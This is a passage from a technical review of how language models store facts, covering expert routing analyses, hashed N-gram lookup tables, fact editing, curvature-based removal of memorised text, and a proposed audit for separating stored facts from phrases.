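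NGM could also understate how much recent tokens can help without stored content. Its models had finished training before the extra vectors were added, so they never learned to use them. A model trained with such vectors from the start might gain more, and a table should have to outperform that model.

Qu and colleagues checked whether the vectors suit the models they go into. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity between the averaged vectors and the hidden states at the first of the two layers was 0.31. It fell to 0.17 when they shuffled positions and to 0.01 with random tokens. But they don't report benchmark scores with shuffled or random vectors, so it isn't certain that having the right N-gram at the right position raised the scores.

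Moving a trained table into another model is a more direct test of its contents. For *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter table, then trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model that used rows from that table. The paper reports that the smaller model could use them. Switching the module off made a substantial difference when it looked up sequences of tokens, but hardly any when it looked up single tokens. If only the original model could use the table's contents, the transplant should have failed. To measure how much those contents helped the smaller model, researchers would also have to give it a random table of the same size.

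## Inspecting what experts and feed-forward layers hold

In a mixture of experts, nearly all the added parameters belong to the experts, so the experts are the place to look for what those parameters store. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) report in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* that the expert layers hold about 95% of the parameters in both models they studied.

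Researchers have to infer what an expert holds, because an expert is a function and its contents can't be read directly. They record which tokens the router sends to the expert and look for what those tokens share. They project the expert's output onto the vocabulary to see which next tokens it makes more likely. Then they disable or edit the expert and measure the effect on the facts it supposedly holds and on control questions whose answers should not change.

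The routing record alone can be misleading, even at the start of this procedure. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that an expert can receive a token and still output a vector close to zero, so they rank tokens by the length of the expert's output multiplied by its routing weight. This product is the size of the change the expert makes to the hidden state.

### From key-value memories to edited facts

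These methods come from work on dense models. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues compared the feed-forward layer with a key-value memory. The two equations differ only in that the memory uses a softmax, which makes its weights add up to 1. On this view, each unit of the layer is one memory entry. An expert in Switch-Base has 2,048 entries, and the 128 experts of one layer together have 262,144.

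Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow. Testing this requires looking at what trained units do, since the equation alone can't confirm it.

Dai and colleagues (2022) looked for "knowledge neurons", the units responsible for individual facts. They gave BERT, a dense model that fills in blanks, statements with the answer missing, and estimated how much each unit contributed to the correct answer. Suppressing the units with the highest estimated contributions made that answer less likely.

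To locate facts in a language model, Meng and colleagues (2022) used prompts such as one asking for the city of the Space Needle. They added noise to the vectors for the name so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring middle layers at the last token of the name often brought the answer back, and the feed-forward layers there seemed to matter most.

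They then edited a fact by changing one matrix. Let *W* be the matrix whose columns are the layer's *v* vectors, and *a* the activations of its units when the model reads the name. In simplified form the edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - W a)\,a^\top}{a^\top a}$$

Multiplying out gives *W′a* = *v*<sub>new</sub>, so the name now produces the new output. An activation vector at right angles to *a* produces the same output as before. The full method also limits changes to the outputs for common inputs that are not at right angles to *a*. A good edit should still work when the question is reworded, and it should not change related facts. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model should answer Rome however the question is phrased, but should still place the Louvre in Paris.

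Hase and colleagues (2023) objected that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact. They found that the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit, and that edits often worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact. This is unsurprising, because the editing formula can write a new output into any layer's matrix, whatever that matrix held before.

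One reply is that the edit may add a new signal that overrides the old answer. Tracing could then be right about where the old fact is, even if an edit elsewhere succeeds. Hase and colleagues tried several other kinds of edit. For one of them, the tracing results were related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

Removal avoids part of the problem because silencing a unit adds nothing new to the model. But it has the same weakness that affected the lookup tables, because a model may need a component to reach a fact stored elsewhere.

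### What tokens in the same expert have in common

Earlier studies disagreed about how experts divide the text. According to Herbst and colleagues, researchers who built the open model OLMoE found experts that specialise in broad domains such as biology or code, while work on OpenMoE, another open family, found that experts respond mainly to the identity of the token or to syntax. The language of the text also matters, mostly in layers near the input and output. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore leave out several layers at both ends of their models, citing evidence that the middle layers represent meaning in much the same way for every language.

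Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in something narrower than a domain but more abstract than a token. They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of two other models. To label each one, they gave a language model the 20 text sequences on which the expert had the greatest effect and the tokens its output promoted, and asked for a one-sentence description. They then used a second prompt to test the description on 20 new sequences, half from that expert and half from others in the layer. Most descriptions had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.8.

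The labels cover very different content. One OLMoE expert in layer 1 responds to pieces of chemical names, such as "amine" in "glutamine", and promotes further word pieces. Another, in layer 15, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Other experts look more like stores of information. One in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iran's provinces, counties and districts and promotes place names. An OLMoE expert in a late layer links "DR" to "Damage Reduction" in text about role-playing games.

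Herbst and colleagues tested the labels by writing new prompts based on them. For example, "We need to address the elephant in the room" tests whether an expert that reacts to "the" promotes "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 prompts each. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer whose output pointed most strongly towards the target word. Experts were idle 80% of the time on prompts written for other experts, but this is a weak control because OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per token, so an expert picked at random would be idle for about 87% of tokens anyway. The result on prompts written for the expert itself is much better evidence, though it only measures how far the expert's output points towards a word. Nobody removed the expert to test whether the model's predictions depended on it.

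Herbst and colleagues also grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's output differed from its layer's average. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. Some of that increase is automatic, because splitting a category into smaller ones can't reduce this kind of measure. Even a broad biology expert would score at least as high with 5,000 clusters as with 10 if the smaller clusters were subdivisions of the larger ones.

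#### Specialised units inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, explain the disagreement by looking inside the experts. They scored each unit by the total size of its contributions to a body of text:

$$I_i = \lVert v_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\, a_i(t)\big)^2}$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the routing weight of the unit's expert for token *t*, *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the unit's activation and *v<sub>i</sub>* is its output vector. They did this for six mixture-of-experts models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and kept the top 6.25% of units for each kind of text.

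Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their selected units, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%. For a given domain, 13% to 23% of experts had significantly more than their share of the units that belonged only to that domain, and together those experts held 66% to 83% of those units. The router also sent these experts more text from that domain, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

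An expert can therefore receive more mathematical text than average and still contain many units for other things, which would explain why some studies found domain experts and others found none. This also makes a whole expert a fairly coarse unit for locating a fact.

However, the domains reflect format as well as content. Zhou and colleagues compared free-form and multiple-choice text on the same subject. Averaged over several selection rates, the two formats shared 35% of their top units, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. Much of the apparent specialisation in medicine may therefore be specialisation in medical exam questions.

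### Why routing logs fall short

An expert that handles most of the chemistry tokens in a corpus may hold chemical facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol, or a way of processing chemical text, such as how to assemble compound names from word pieces or balance an equation. The routing logs would look the same in either case, because the expert would attract the same tokens.

In the extreme case of fixed hashing, Clark and colleagues assigned each token to an expert by the token's number in the vocabulary. The complete routing log was therefore predictable before training began, when the experts contained only random numbers. The log would show perfect specialisation by token but nothing about what the experts later learned.

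Learned routing has a milder version of this problem. Zhou and colleagues followed OLMoE through training and picked out 240 intervals between saved checkpoints. In each interval, at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts, but the ranking of units by importance changed noticeably (rank correlation below 0.90). On new text, 209 of the 240 intervals met both conditions again. So what an expert does with its tokens can change while the tokens stay nearly the same.

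Projecting outputs onto the vocabulary gives useful but inconclusive evidence of what an expert or feed-forward layer stores. An expert that promotes "ethanol" may have retrieved a fact or completed a word that an earlier layer had already determined. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is also unreliable in early layers.

Silencing the chemistry expert would be more informative with three sets of questions. The first would ask for chemical facts without a source, the second would supply a passage containing the answers, and the third would supply passages about invented compounds. Accuracy should fall only on the first set if the expert holds facts, but on all three if it processes chemical text. Questions about history would show whether accuracy also falls outside chemistry.

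### Silencing the experts behind a fact

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, blocked experts for whole classes of facts, such as the capitals of countries. They scored each unit by how much adding its output to the hidden state raised the log probability of the correct answer. For each class, they found the experts that contained most of the 100 highest-scoring units and blocked up to ten of those experts. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

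| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE, before and after blocking ten | OLMoE, before and after blocking ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country and capital | 0.71, 0.40 | 1.00, 0.76 |
| Country and language | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.96, 0.68 |
| Person and birthplace | 0.85, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.60 |
| Fruit and inside colour | 0.74, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.41 |
| Object and category | 0.83, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.66 |

(The paper's abstract gives a drop of 76% for OLMoE, but in its table the score for capitals falls *to* 0.76, a drop of 24%.)

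OLMoE lost a lot of accuracy in every row, while Qwen1.5-MoE did so only on capitals and fruit colours. Li and colleagues attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's resilience to its greater depth and to its shared experts, which run for every token. The two models differ in many other ways, so their explanation is only a plausible guess.

The same experts recur across relations. Expert 56 in layer 13 of OLMoE and expert 59 in layer 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE are each among their model's top five for capitals, languages and birthplaces. These experts could hold many geographical facts, or they could do something all such questions require, such as recognising that the answer should be a place or a language. The main results don't include a comparison with blocking ten random experts, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage is specific to the chosen ones.

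#### Tracing one fact at a time

Bandarkar and colleagues used better controls and worked with single facts. Their method uses the fact that a model often answers a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. They asked hundreds of questions in 12 to 42 languages and compared each expert's routing weights between the correct and incorrect answers. They selected experts whose weights were reliably higher when the model was right, based on a rank test and a minimum difference in medians. They excluded the first and last layers, subtracted each language's average weights, and dropped experts that were prominent in many questions. They kept at most 25 experts per question.

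They then silenced those experts and asked the question again. For comparison, they silenced the experts they had found for a different question, or an equal number of random experts.

| Share of correct answers that became wrong | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Experts found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

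On average, the researchers silenced 20 of 5,760 experts in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their results are the best evidence so far that particular experts matter for particular facts. One of the three question sets is entirely about prehistory. In that set, silencing a question's own experts in GLM-4.5-Air spoiled 47.5% of the correct answers, while silencing another question's experts spoiled 8.0%. If the researchers exchanged experts only within each set, as the separate results for each set suggest, this comparison also rules out the explanation that the silenced experts handle text about prehistory in general.

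The contrast doesn't rule out the possibility that an expert processes the words "stone tools" without holding the name of the species that first made them. Two questions with the same subject but different answers would be a stricter control than two questions about different things.

Bandarkar and colleagues state that their method finds experts that matter for retrieving a fact, but doesn't establish that those experts store it. They also tried the reverse intervention, raising the router's scores for the same experts in all languages, but this did not help the model answer. If the experts held the whole fact and only needed to run, raising their scores should have helped at least sometimes. They suggest that the experts also depend on information from earlier layers.

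More than half of the correct answers stayed correct after silencing in both models, and only 69 of 381 questions became unanswerable in every language for GLM-4.5-Air. The models may store facts more than once or retrieve them in other ways. Silencing had less effect on questions that the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. The method can't be used on facts that a model gets right in every language, so the results describe rather fragile knowledge and may not hold for well-known facts.

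### Separating weights by curvature

These studies all start from a known fact or topic and look for the parts of the model responsible for it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the weights and examines which ones are used across many inputs.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Suppose one direction helps with only one memorised passage out of 10,000, and has a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the rest. Its average curvature is 0.01. A direction that helps with every passage and has a curvature of 1 on each has an average of 1. Removing directions with low average curvature should therefore destroy memorised passages and leave shared skills mostly intact.

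Computing the curvature for every pair of weights in a large model is impractical. Merullo and colleagues use K-FAC, an approximation that needs only two much smaller matrices for each weight matrix *W*:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

Here *a* is the input to *W* and *g* is the gradient of the loss at its output, averaged over about 20 million tokens. *A* and *G* each have a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and each direction has an eigenvalue. Pairing direction *i* of *G* with direction *j* of *A* gives one component of *W*, whose approximate curvature is the product of their eigenvalues, λ<sub>*i*</sub>μ<sub>*j*</sub>. The researchers sorted the components by curvature, kept the highest until they had 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2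 7B, a dense model.

| What the edited model had to do | Share of original performance kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Answer questions with a source text | 93% to 99% |
| Answer factual questions without one | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Recite memorised text | 3% to 16% |

After the edit, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on passages from the training text, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on famous quotations. The edit also did substantial general damage, raising perplexity on other text from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of about 0.18 nats. But that damage would not explain why recall fell while performance on reading and logic held up. The drop in recall was also uneven. Accuracy on which person runs a company, one of the rarest relations in the set, fell by 78%, while accuracy on a country's largest city, one of the most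 common, hardly changed. The ranking used to compare the relations only approximates their frequency.

The losses in arithmetic make the results harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised sums, which would be another case of storage, or it may have a precise procedure for addition that few other inputs use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Low curvature identifies weights with a narrow use, which can be storing a fact or performing a specialised computation.

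The grouping also fits poorly with Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, in which adding experts kept improving recall but eventually hurt school arithmetic. If added parameters simply provided more room for narrowly used weights, arithmetic should have improved along with recall.

Curvature may not be essential to the effect either. Merullo and colleagues also removed the smallest components of the weight matrices by singular value decomposition, which needs no data. At its best settings, this method reduced recitation in the 7-billion-parameter model to 3.0% on training passages and 17.5% on quotations, at a slightly lower perplexity. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature method and 39.6% after singular value decomposition.

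Merullo and colleagues tested dense language models and image classifiers, not mixtures of experts. Applying their method to experts would require choosing which tokens to average curvature over. If the average covers all tokens, every weight in a rarely used expert has low curvature because the expert seldom runs. If it covers only the expert's own tokens, a direction that all those tokens use looks general even when they all come from text about Iranian districts. A useful comparison would report both averages, then remove equal amounts of low-curvature weight from a mixture and from a dense model with the same active parameters. If added experts mostly store content, the mixture should lose more recall than the dense model, but the two should answer questions about a supplied text about equally well.

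## Inspecting lookup tables entry by entry

A row in a lookup table is easier to examine than an expert because it is a fixed list of numbers, but the numbers are hard to interpret by themselves. Chen and colleagues found that the rows of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash look much like random draws from a bell curve. The largest of a row's 256 numbers is typically about three times their root-mean-square size, as it would be in noise, so no single position stands out as a marker for a concept such as royalty or France. To learn what a row holds, researchers have to look at which inputs retrieve it and how it changes the output.

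### Tracing one row

The trace starts with a list of the N-grams that reach the row. For an Engram table, a program can make this list from the hash formula without running the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 99,092 distinct tokens after normalisation, which allow about 9.8 billion pairs, and each of its two-token tables has about 16 million rows. Hashing every pair would find about 610 pairs per row, most of which never occur in real text. Three tokens allow nearly 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, so for longer keys it is more practical to hash only the sequences in a large sample of text.

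Researchers can use the same sample to count how often the model would read each row. Chen and colleagues used 115 million tokens of public training text and found that, in a two-token table, 0.33% of the rows received half of all the reads, and half of the rows received none. Every occurrence of an N-gram in training can change its rows, so if one N-gram accounts for nearly all of a row's reads, the row's content probably comes mostly from that N-gram.

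Decoding the row is fairly simple because the value projection is linear. It splits into one block per table, and the module's output before gating is a sum:

$$v = \sum_j W_V^{(j)} e_j$$

The row *e<sub>j</sub>* fetched from table *j* contributes *W<sub>V</sub>*<sup>(*j*)</sup>*e<sub>j</sub>*. Projecting this vector onto the vocabulary shows which next tokens the row promotes. If the rows for "Alexander the" promote "Great", they probably store a set phrase.

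An unreadable result is harder to interpret. One of the two modules in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is at the second layer, where projection onto the vocabulary is unreliable. A row may also hold an intermediate result that only later layers can use. For such a row, a better method would be to insert the vector into a hidden state and have the model describe it in words, as in the "Diana, Princess of Wales" example.

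The gate needs a separate check, because a row can decode neatly and still have almost no effect. This would be true of every row in Metis-1.6, where the gates stayed nearly shut. Each occurrence of an N-gram has its own gate value, which depends on the hidden state and on all the rows fetched there. According to Chen and colleagues' measurements, the gate in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash responds mainly to one or two of a row's 256 directions, while the value projection passes on nearly all of them. An edit could therefore replace most of a row's content without changing the gate value much.

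The last step is to delete or swap the content. Since the program can locate each occurrence of an N-gram, it can replace the fetched vectors at only those positions, without changing the table. Swapping in the rows of a similar phrase disrupts the model less than setting the vectors to zero, because the later layers still receive the kind of vector they were trained on. If "Princess of Wales" fetches the rows of "Duke of York", answers about the princess should change without affecting answers about unrelated topics such as photosynthesis.

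### When the hidden state chooses the address

Listing the inputs that reach a given slot is much harder for a memory layer, because the query comes from the hidden state. Whether a token reaches the slot can depend on the whole preceding text and every parameter in the earlier layers. Researchers have to run the model on a large sample and record which tokens reach the slot. Their list is never complete, and further training of the earlier layers can make it wrong.

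When tokens determine the addresses, the list stays correct as long as the tokenizer and the hash do not change. Researchers can also use it to confirm that a particular sentence never accesses a particular row, which would take far more work for a memory layer.

The drawback is that a word with two meanings gets the same content for both. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) combines the two kinds of address. The current token selects a row, and the hidden state then selects a few of the slots within that row. In the largest model, each attention head uses 2 of 12 slots. An investigator therefore knows that a slot belongs to "bank", but has to run the model to find out whether the slot is used for the riverbank or the financial meaning.

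To test whether the slots separate meanings, Li, Sigal and Liao compared slot choices for 670 pairs of sentences that share a word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes not. Of the 144 combinations of layer and head, 117 had more similar slot weights for same-sense pairs, and 110 had more overlap in the selected slots. If sense made no difference, we would expect about 72 for each. Heads in one model aren't independent, so these counts somewhat overstate the evidence.

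Two sentences about river banks tend to share a topic as well as a sense of "bank", so the router may be choosing slots by topic instead. The comparison shows only which slots the model reads, not what they contain or whether the model's answers depend on them. According to the paper, establishing a benefit would require causal interventions.

### One row, many N-grams

Hashing complicates the trace because unrelated N-grams share rows. Suppose the training text contains 100 million distinct pairs of tokens, and a model has eight tables for pairs with 1.73 million rows each, about the size of those in the larger Metis-1.6 model. Each row then serves

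$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{1{,}730{,}000} \approx 58 \text{ pairs}$$

In the first table, "of Wales" might share its row with "seven lemons", "gasket for" and 55 other pairs. In the second table it shares a row with a different set. If the eight hashes behave like independent random choices, the probability that two given pairs share all eight rows is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1{,}730{,}000}\right)^8 \approx 10^{-50}$$

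Only about one pair in a thousand shares two of its eight rows with another pair. The combination of rows therefore identifies "of Wales", although no single row does. A row has no single meaning, so it is more useful to decode the sum of all eight contributions.

A unique combination of rows doesn't guarantee unique content, however. Giving each of the 100 million pairs eight rows of its own would take 800 million rows, but the tables have only 13.8 million. About 58 pairs therefore share each row on average, and the frequent pairs have more influence on its content. If one pair occurs 100,000 times in training and the 57 others that share its row occur 10 times each, the frequent pair accounts for more than 99% of the occurrences that can change the row. Decoding that row would reveal the frequent pair's content and almost nothing about the others.

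A crude calculation shows how crowded such tables are. Suppose all pairs are equally common, each pair requires a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, and each row holds the sum of the vectors for its pairs. Adding up the eight rows for "of Wales" gives its own vector eight times, plus about 460 vectors for other pairs. Unrelated vectors partly cancel, so the 460 have a combined length of about √460 ≈ 21, compared with 8 for the "of Wales" vectors. With the 16 million rows per table of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same 100 million pairs would add only about 42 unwanted vectors, with a combined length of about 6.5.

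Real training can do better than plain sums because it adjusts all the rows together and because some real pairs are much more common than others. But the calculation suggests that decoding should work best for frequent N-grams and large tables, and that a garbled result for a rare name could come from its neighbours.

### What the gates let through

Cheng and colleagues looked at the gates of Engram-27B on sample sentences. The gates opened at the last token of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", and of phrases such as "By the way". In Chinese text they opened on "Four Great Inventions" and on the name of the physician Zhang Zhongjing. We would expect this if the table holds content for fixed sequences of words.

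These examples are selected, though. The model carries four parallel versions of the hidden state, and each of its two modules has a separate gate for each version, so every token has eight gate values. According to a footnote, not every gate showed an interpretable pattern, and the researchers displayed the values that best matched the phrases. If each gate independently had a 10% chance of looking like a phrase detector by accident, at least one of the eight would look like one 57% of the time. The pictures show that some gates respond to names and phrases, but they reveal little about what the module does on average.

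Chen and colleagues' October 2026 study of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the averages. Their aim was compression, and they wanted to know which lookups need precise contents. They estimated the importance of each lookup as

$$I = \Big(\sum_{m=1}^{4} \alpha_m^2\Big)\, \tau_j\, \lVert e_j \rVert^2$$

The α's are the four gate values at that position, τ<sub>*j*</sub> measures how much the value projection amplifies rows from table *j*, and the last factor is the squared length of the row. A lookup with a high score can change the hidden state a lot, so an error in its contents does more harm.

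They then grouped the lookups for 4,000 PopQA questions by how often the row came up in their counting sample. These are the figures for the two-token tables of the first module:

| Reads of the row in the sample | Share of lookups | Share of importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.2% | 22.7% |
| 1 to 100 | 38.7% | 59.5% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| More than 1,000 | 31.8% | 3.8% |

Rows that the model reads very often contribute very little, mostly because their gates are small and partly because the rows are shorter vectors. For example, in the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate is 0.035 at "The", whose two-token rows appeared about half a million times in the sample. The same gate is between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", whose rows appeared at most 15 times.

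The pattern also holds outside trivia questions. Gate size and row frequency were negatively correlated in English, Chinese and code, for both modules and all three N-gram lengths, with the gates averaged over the four versions of the hidden state. The correlations ranged from −0.63 for token pairs in code to −0.02 for four-token sequences in Chinese.

This is somewhat at odds with the open gate at "By the way", a very common phrase. But the two results come from different models, and a weak average tendency allows many exceptions. The length of training may also matter. Chen and colleagues cite a small model, trained on 82 million tokens, in which the gate favoured frequent N-grams, though less so as training went on. A model trained for longer may have learned the common phrases in its other layers and come to use the table mostly for rare names. Nobody has shown this directly. Comparing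 gates from successive checkpoints of one large model would be a good test.

The importance score is only an estimate, so Chen and colleagues also tested it by measuring accuracy on PopQA. They started with every row compressed to about one bit per number, then restored a second bit for 41% of the lookups. Restoring the second bit for all lookups would have raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

| How they chose the 41% | Share of the 3.0 points recovered |
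| --- | --- |
| Importance, using the gate at that position | 96% |
| Importance, using the row's average gate | 58% |
| At random | 41% |
| Most frequently read rows | 34% |

This is good causal evidence that the contents behind large gates matter for rare facts. It also shows why an inspection has to look at individual occurrences, since the same row can affect the hidden state very differently in different contexts. One row for "a good" had a summed squared gate of 0.0456 in a sentence about the key to a good holiday, but 0.0008 where the text said there was "a good and clear" reason.

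Context affects the gate more in layer 15 than in layer 2. For rows that came up at least 20 times in reading-test passages, the 90th percentile of the squared gate was typically 4.3 times the 10th percentile in layer 15 and 2.0 times in layer 2. Because the row's identity largely determines the gate in layer 2, an auditor needs fairly few example sentences for that layer but many more for layer 15.

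None of this reveals whether the rows at "Pianoplayers" hold the author's name or only identify the book.

### Entries copied from another model

Building a table's entries deliberately is one way to know more about what they contain. Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Grafting*, took the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens and ran each through an already trained model, usually Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They saved the hidden state at each sequence's last token and used these vectors as a frozen table for a much smaller model. The smaller model looks up the longest sequence that exactly matches the recent text. When nothing matches, it uses an ordinary hashed Engram table.

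This removes two of the difficulties above. Each saved entry belongs to exactly one N-gram, so it has no collisions, and its origin is fully known. The entry never changes while the small model trains, so it can't hold anything from that model's training text. It can hold only what the larger model computed from two to four tokens in isolation, which may include facts the larger model had learned about a name.

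Knowing how a vector was made does not tell us what information it contains. The entry for "Princess of Wales" has 2,048 numbers, which could encode a royal title, a link to Diana, the likely next words, or all of these. The small model also learns its own projection of the entry and may use only part of the entry. *Memory Grafting* reports a test at positions where a sequence matched, in which the gates were open to some degree and the fetched vectors changed the predicted probabilities. The test measures how the model uses the table but does not decode individual entries into words.

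Decoding should be easier here than for a trained table, because the source model still exists. An investigator could put the saved vector back into the layer it came from and have the source model describe it, then repeat this after removing whatever the small model's projection discards. Comparing the two descriptions would distinguish the information in an entry from the part that reaches the small model.

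The benchmark results give some indirect evidence about what the entries contain. With 2.8 billion trainable parameters, the average score over nine benchmarks was 51.95 for the mixture of experts alone, 52.43 with a trained Engram table and 53.86 with grafted entries. The nine don't include a test like PopQA or TriviaQA, so the gains could come from better handling of phrases without any improvement in factual recall.

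A comparison between source models is more useful because the N-grams stayed the same and only the vectors changed. In a smaller model with 0.92 billion trainable parameters, scores averaged 46.98 across benchmarks with entries from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 45.83 with entries from GLM-4.7-Flash. Many of the GLM vectors point in nearly the same direction, so they barely distinguish one phrase from another. The difference in scores suggests that distinct entries help beyond the effect of having a lookup at all. The evidence is weak because about half of the difference comes from one benchmark, BoolQ, on which the scores of these small models vary widely.

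The result also depended on which layer of the source model the vectors came from. Vectors from around the sixth layer lowered the training loss most, and vectors from deeper layers could raise it. The paper attributes this to earlier layers representing local phrases in a form that a small model can use. If so, the useful part of these entries is closer to an assembled phrase than to a finished answer.

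### Changing selected entries

If the entries store facts, changing only a few entries should be enough to add a fact. Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, using memory layers like those Berges and colleagues built. They trained the model on new facts but updated only the entries that it used heavily for the new text and little for ordinary training text.

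To choose the slots they used TF-IDF, a score from document search. In outline it is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\ln\frac{B+1}{B_i+1}$$

Here *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times the model reads slot *i* while processing the new text, *B* is the number of batches sampled from ordinary training text, and *B<sub>i</sub>* is the number of those batches in which the model reads the slot. If *B* is 1,000 and the model reads two slots equally often on the new text, a slot read in one ordinary batch scores 59 times as high as a slot read in 900. Training then changes only the first slot.

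The researchers measured forgetting by the model's score on Natural Questions. After the model learned the new facts, its score fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters and by 71% with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices. It fell by only 11% when they updated the selected slots, and the model learned about as many of the new facts as it did with the other two methods.

Memory slots can therefore hold new facts without much damage to old ones. This is more direct evidence than the effect of deleting slots, because the rest of the model stayed the same and the new information could only be stored in the slots. It doesn't show that the slots also held the model's old facts, or that each fact has its own slot. The remaining 11% drop suggests that the new facts used some of the same parameters as the old ones.

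In a hashed table, finding the rows would be easy, but changing them would affect more unrelated N-grams. Suppose an editor wants to alter the vector for "of Wales" and divides the change equally among its eight rows. In the example with 1.73 million rows per table, about 460 other pairs would each receive an eighth of that change. With 16 million rows per table, about 42 would. Putting the whole change in one row would affect fewer pairs, but each of them eight times as strongly. The editor could reduce the harm by choosing rows whose other N-grams are rare, using the hash and a count of the training text to identify them in advance.

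### An audit that separates facts from phrases

Suppose replacing the rows for "Alexander the Great" means the model can no longer correctly answer who taught him. The rows may hold the fact that it was Aristotle. They may only identify Alexander, while an expert holds the fact. Or they may hold only words that often appear near his name, including "Aristotle". Tracing a row and replacing its contents, as described above, can't distinguish these cases without asking the model further questions.

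Some of those questions should refer to the subject without using the N-gram. For example, "Who taught the Macedonian king who conquered Persia?" doesn't fetch the rows for "the Great", and neither does the king's name in Greek letters. The model would have to answer immediately, because writing out the familiar name first would fetch those rows. If it still answers correctly, the fact must also be stored outside them. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have recognised the king.

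Facts that the table can't contain would provide the missing control. Researchers could freeze the table of a finished model and train the remaining parameters on invented facts about names it already knows, such as a made-up favourite food for Alexander. They would use varied wordings and continue until the model answered these questions about as confidently as questions on old facts. Replacing the name's rows should then have different effects:

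| What the name's rows hold | Old facts after replacement | Invented facts after replacement | Old facts when the question avoids the N-gram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words that tend to follow the name | Mostly survive, except where the answer is one of those words | Survive | Survive |
| The identity of the person | Suffer | Suffer about equally | Survive if the model recognises the description |
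| The facts themselves | Suffer | Mostly survive | Fail, although the model recognises the description |

The invented facts also help with interpreting the last column. If the model can use the description to answer questions about the invented facts but not the old ones, failure to recognise the person is a poor explanation. A mixed result is quite likely, since rows could hold both an identity and a few well-known facts. The difference between the damage to old facts and the damage to invented ones would then give a rough estimate of how much depends on facts in the rows.

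The replacement has to cover every lookup that involves the name. "Pianoplayers" is three tokens long, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses keys of two, three and four tokens. If enough text comes before and after the name, four pairs, five triples and six four-token sequences contain at least one of its tokens. With eight tables for each length and two modules, that makes 15 × 8 × 2 = 240 row reads. An auditor who replaced only the rows for the complete name could miss most of them and wrongly conclude that the table didn't matter.

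For comparison, the researchers should replace 240 lookups with similar gates and vector lengths elsewhere in the same questions, and also check unrelated questions. They should include both obscure and famous names, because the gates and the compression results both suggest that the table matters most for obscure ones. Replacing the vectors as the model fetches them, instead of editing the table, avoids affecting other N-grams that share an entry through a collision. Only the invented facts require training, so the researchers could run most of this audit on models that anyone can download.
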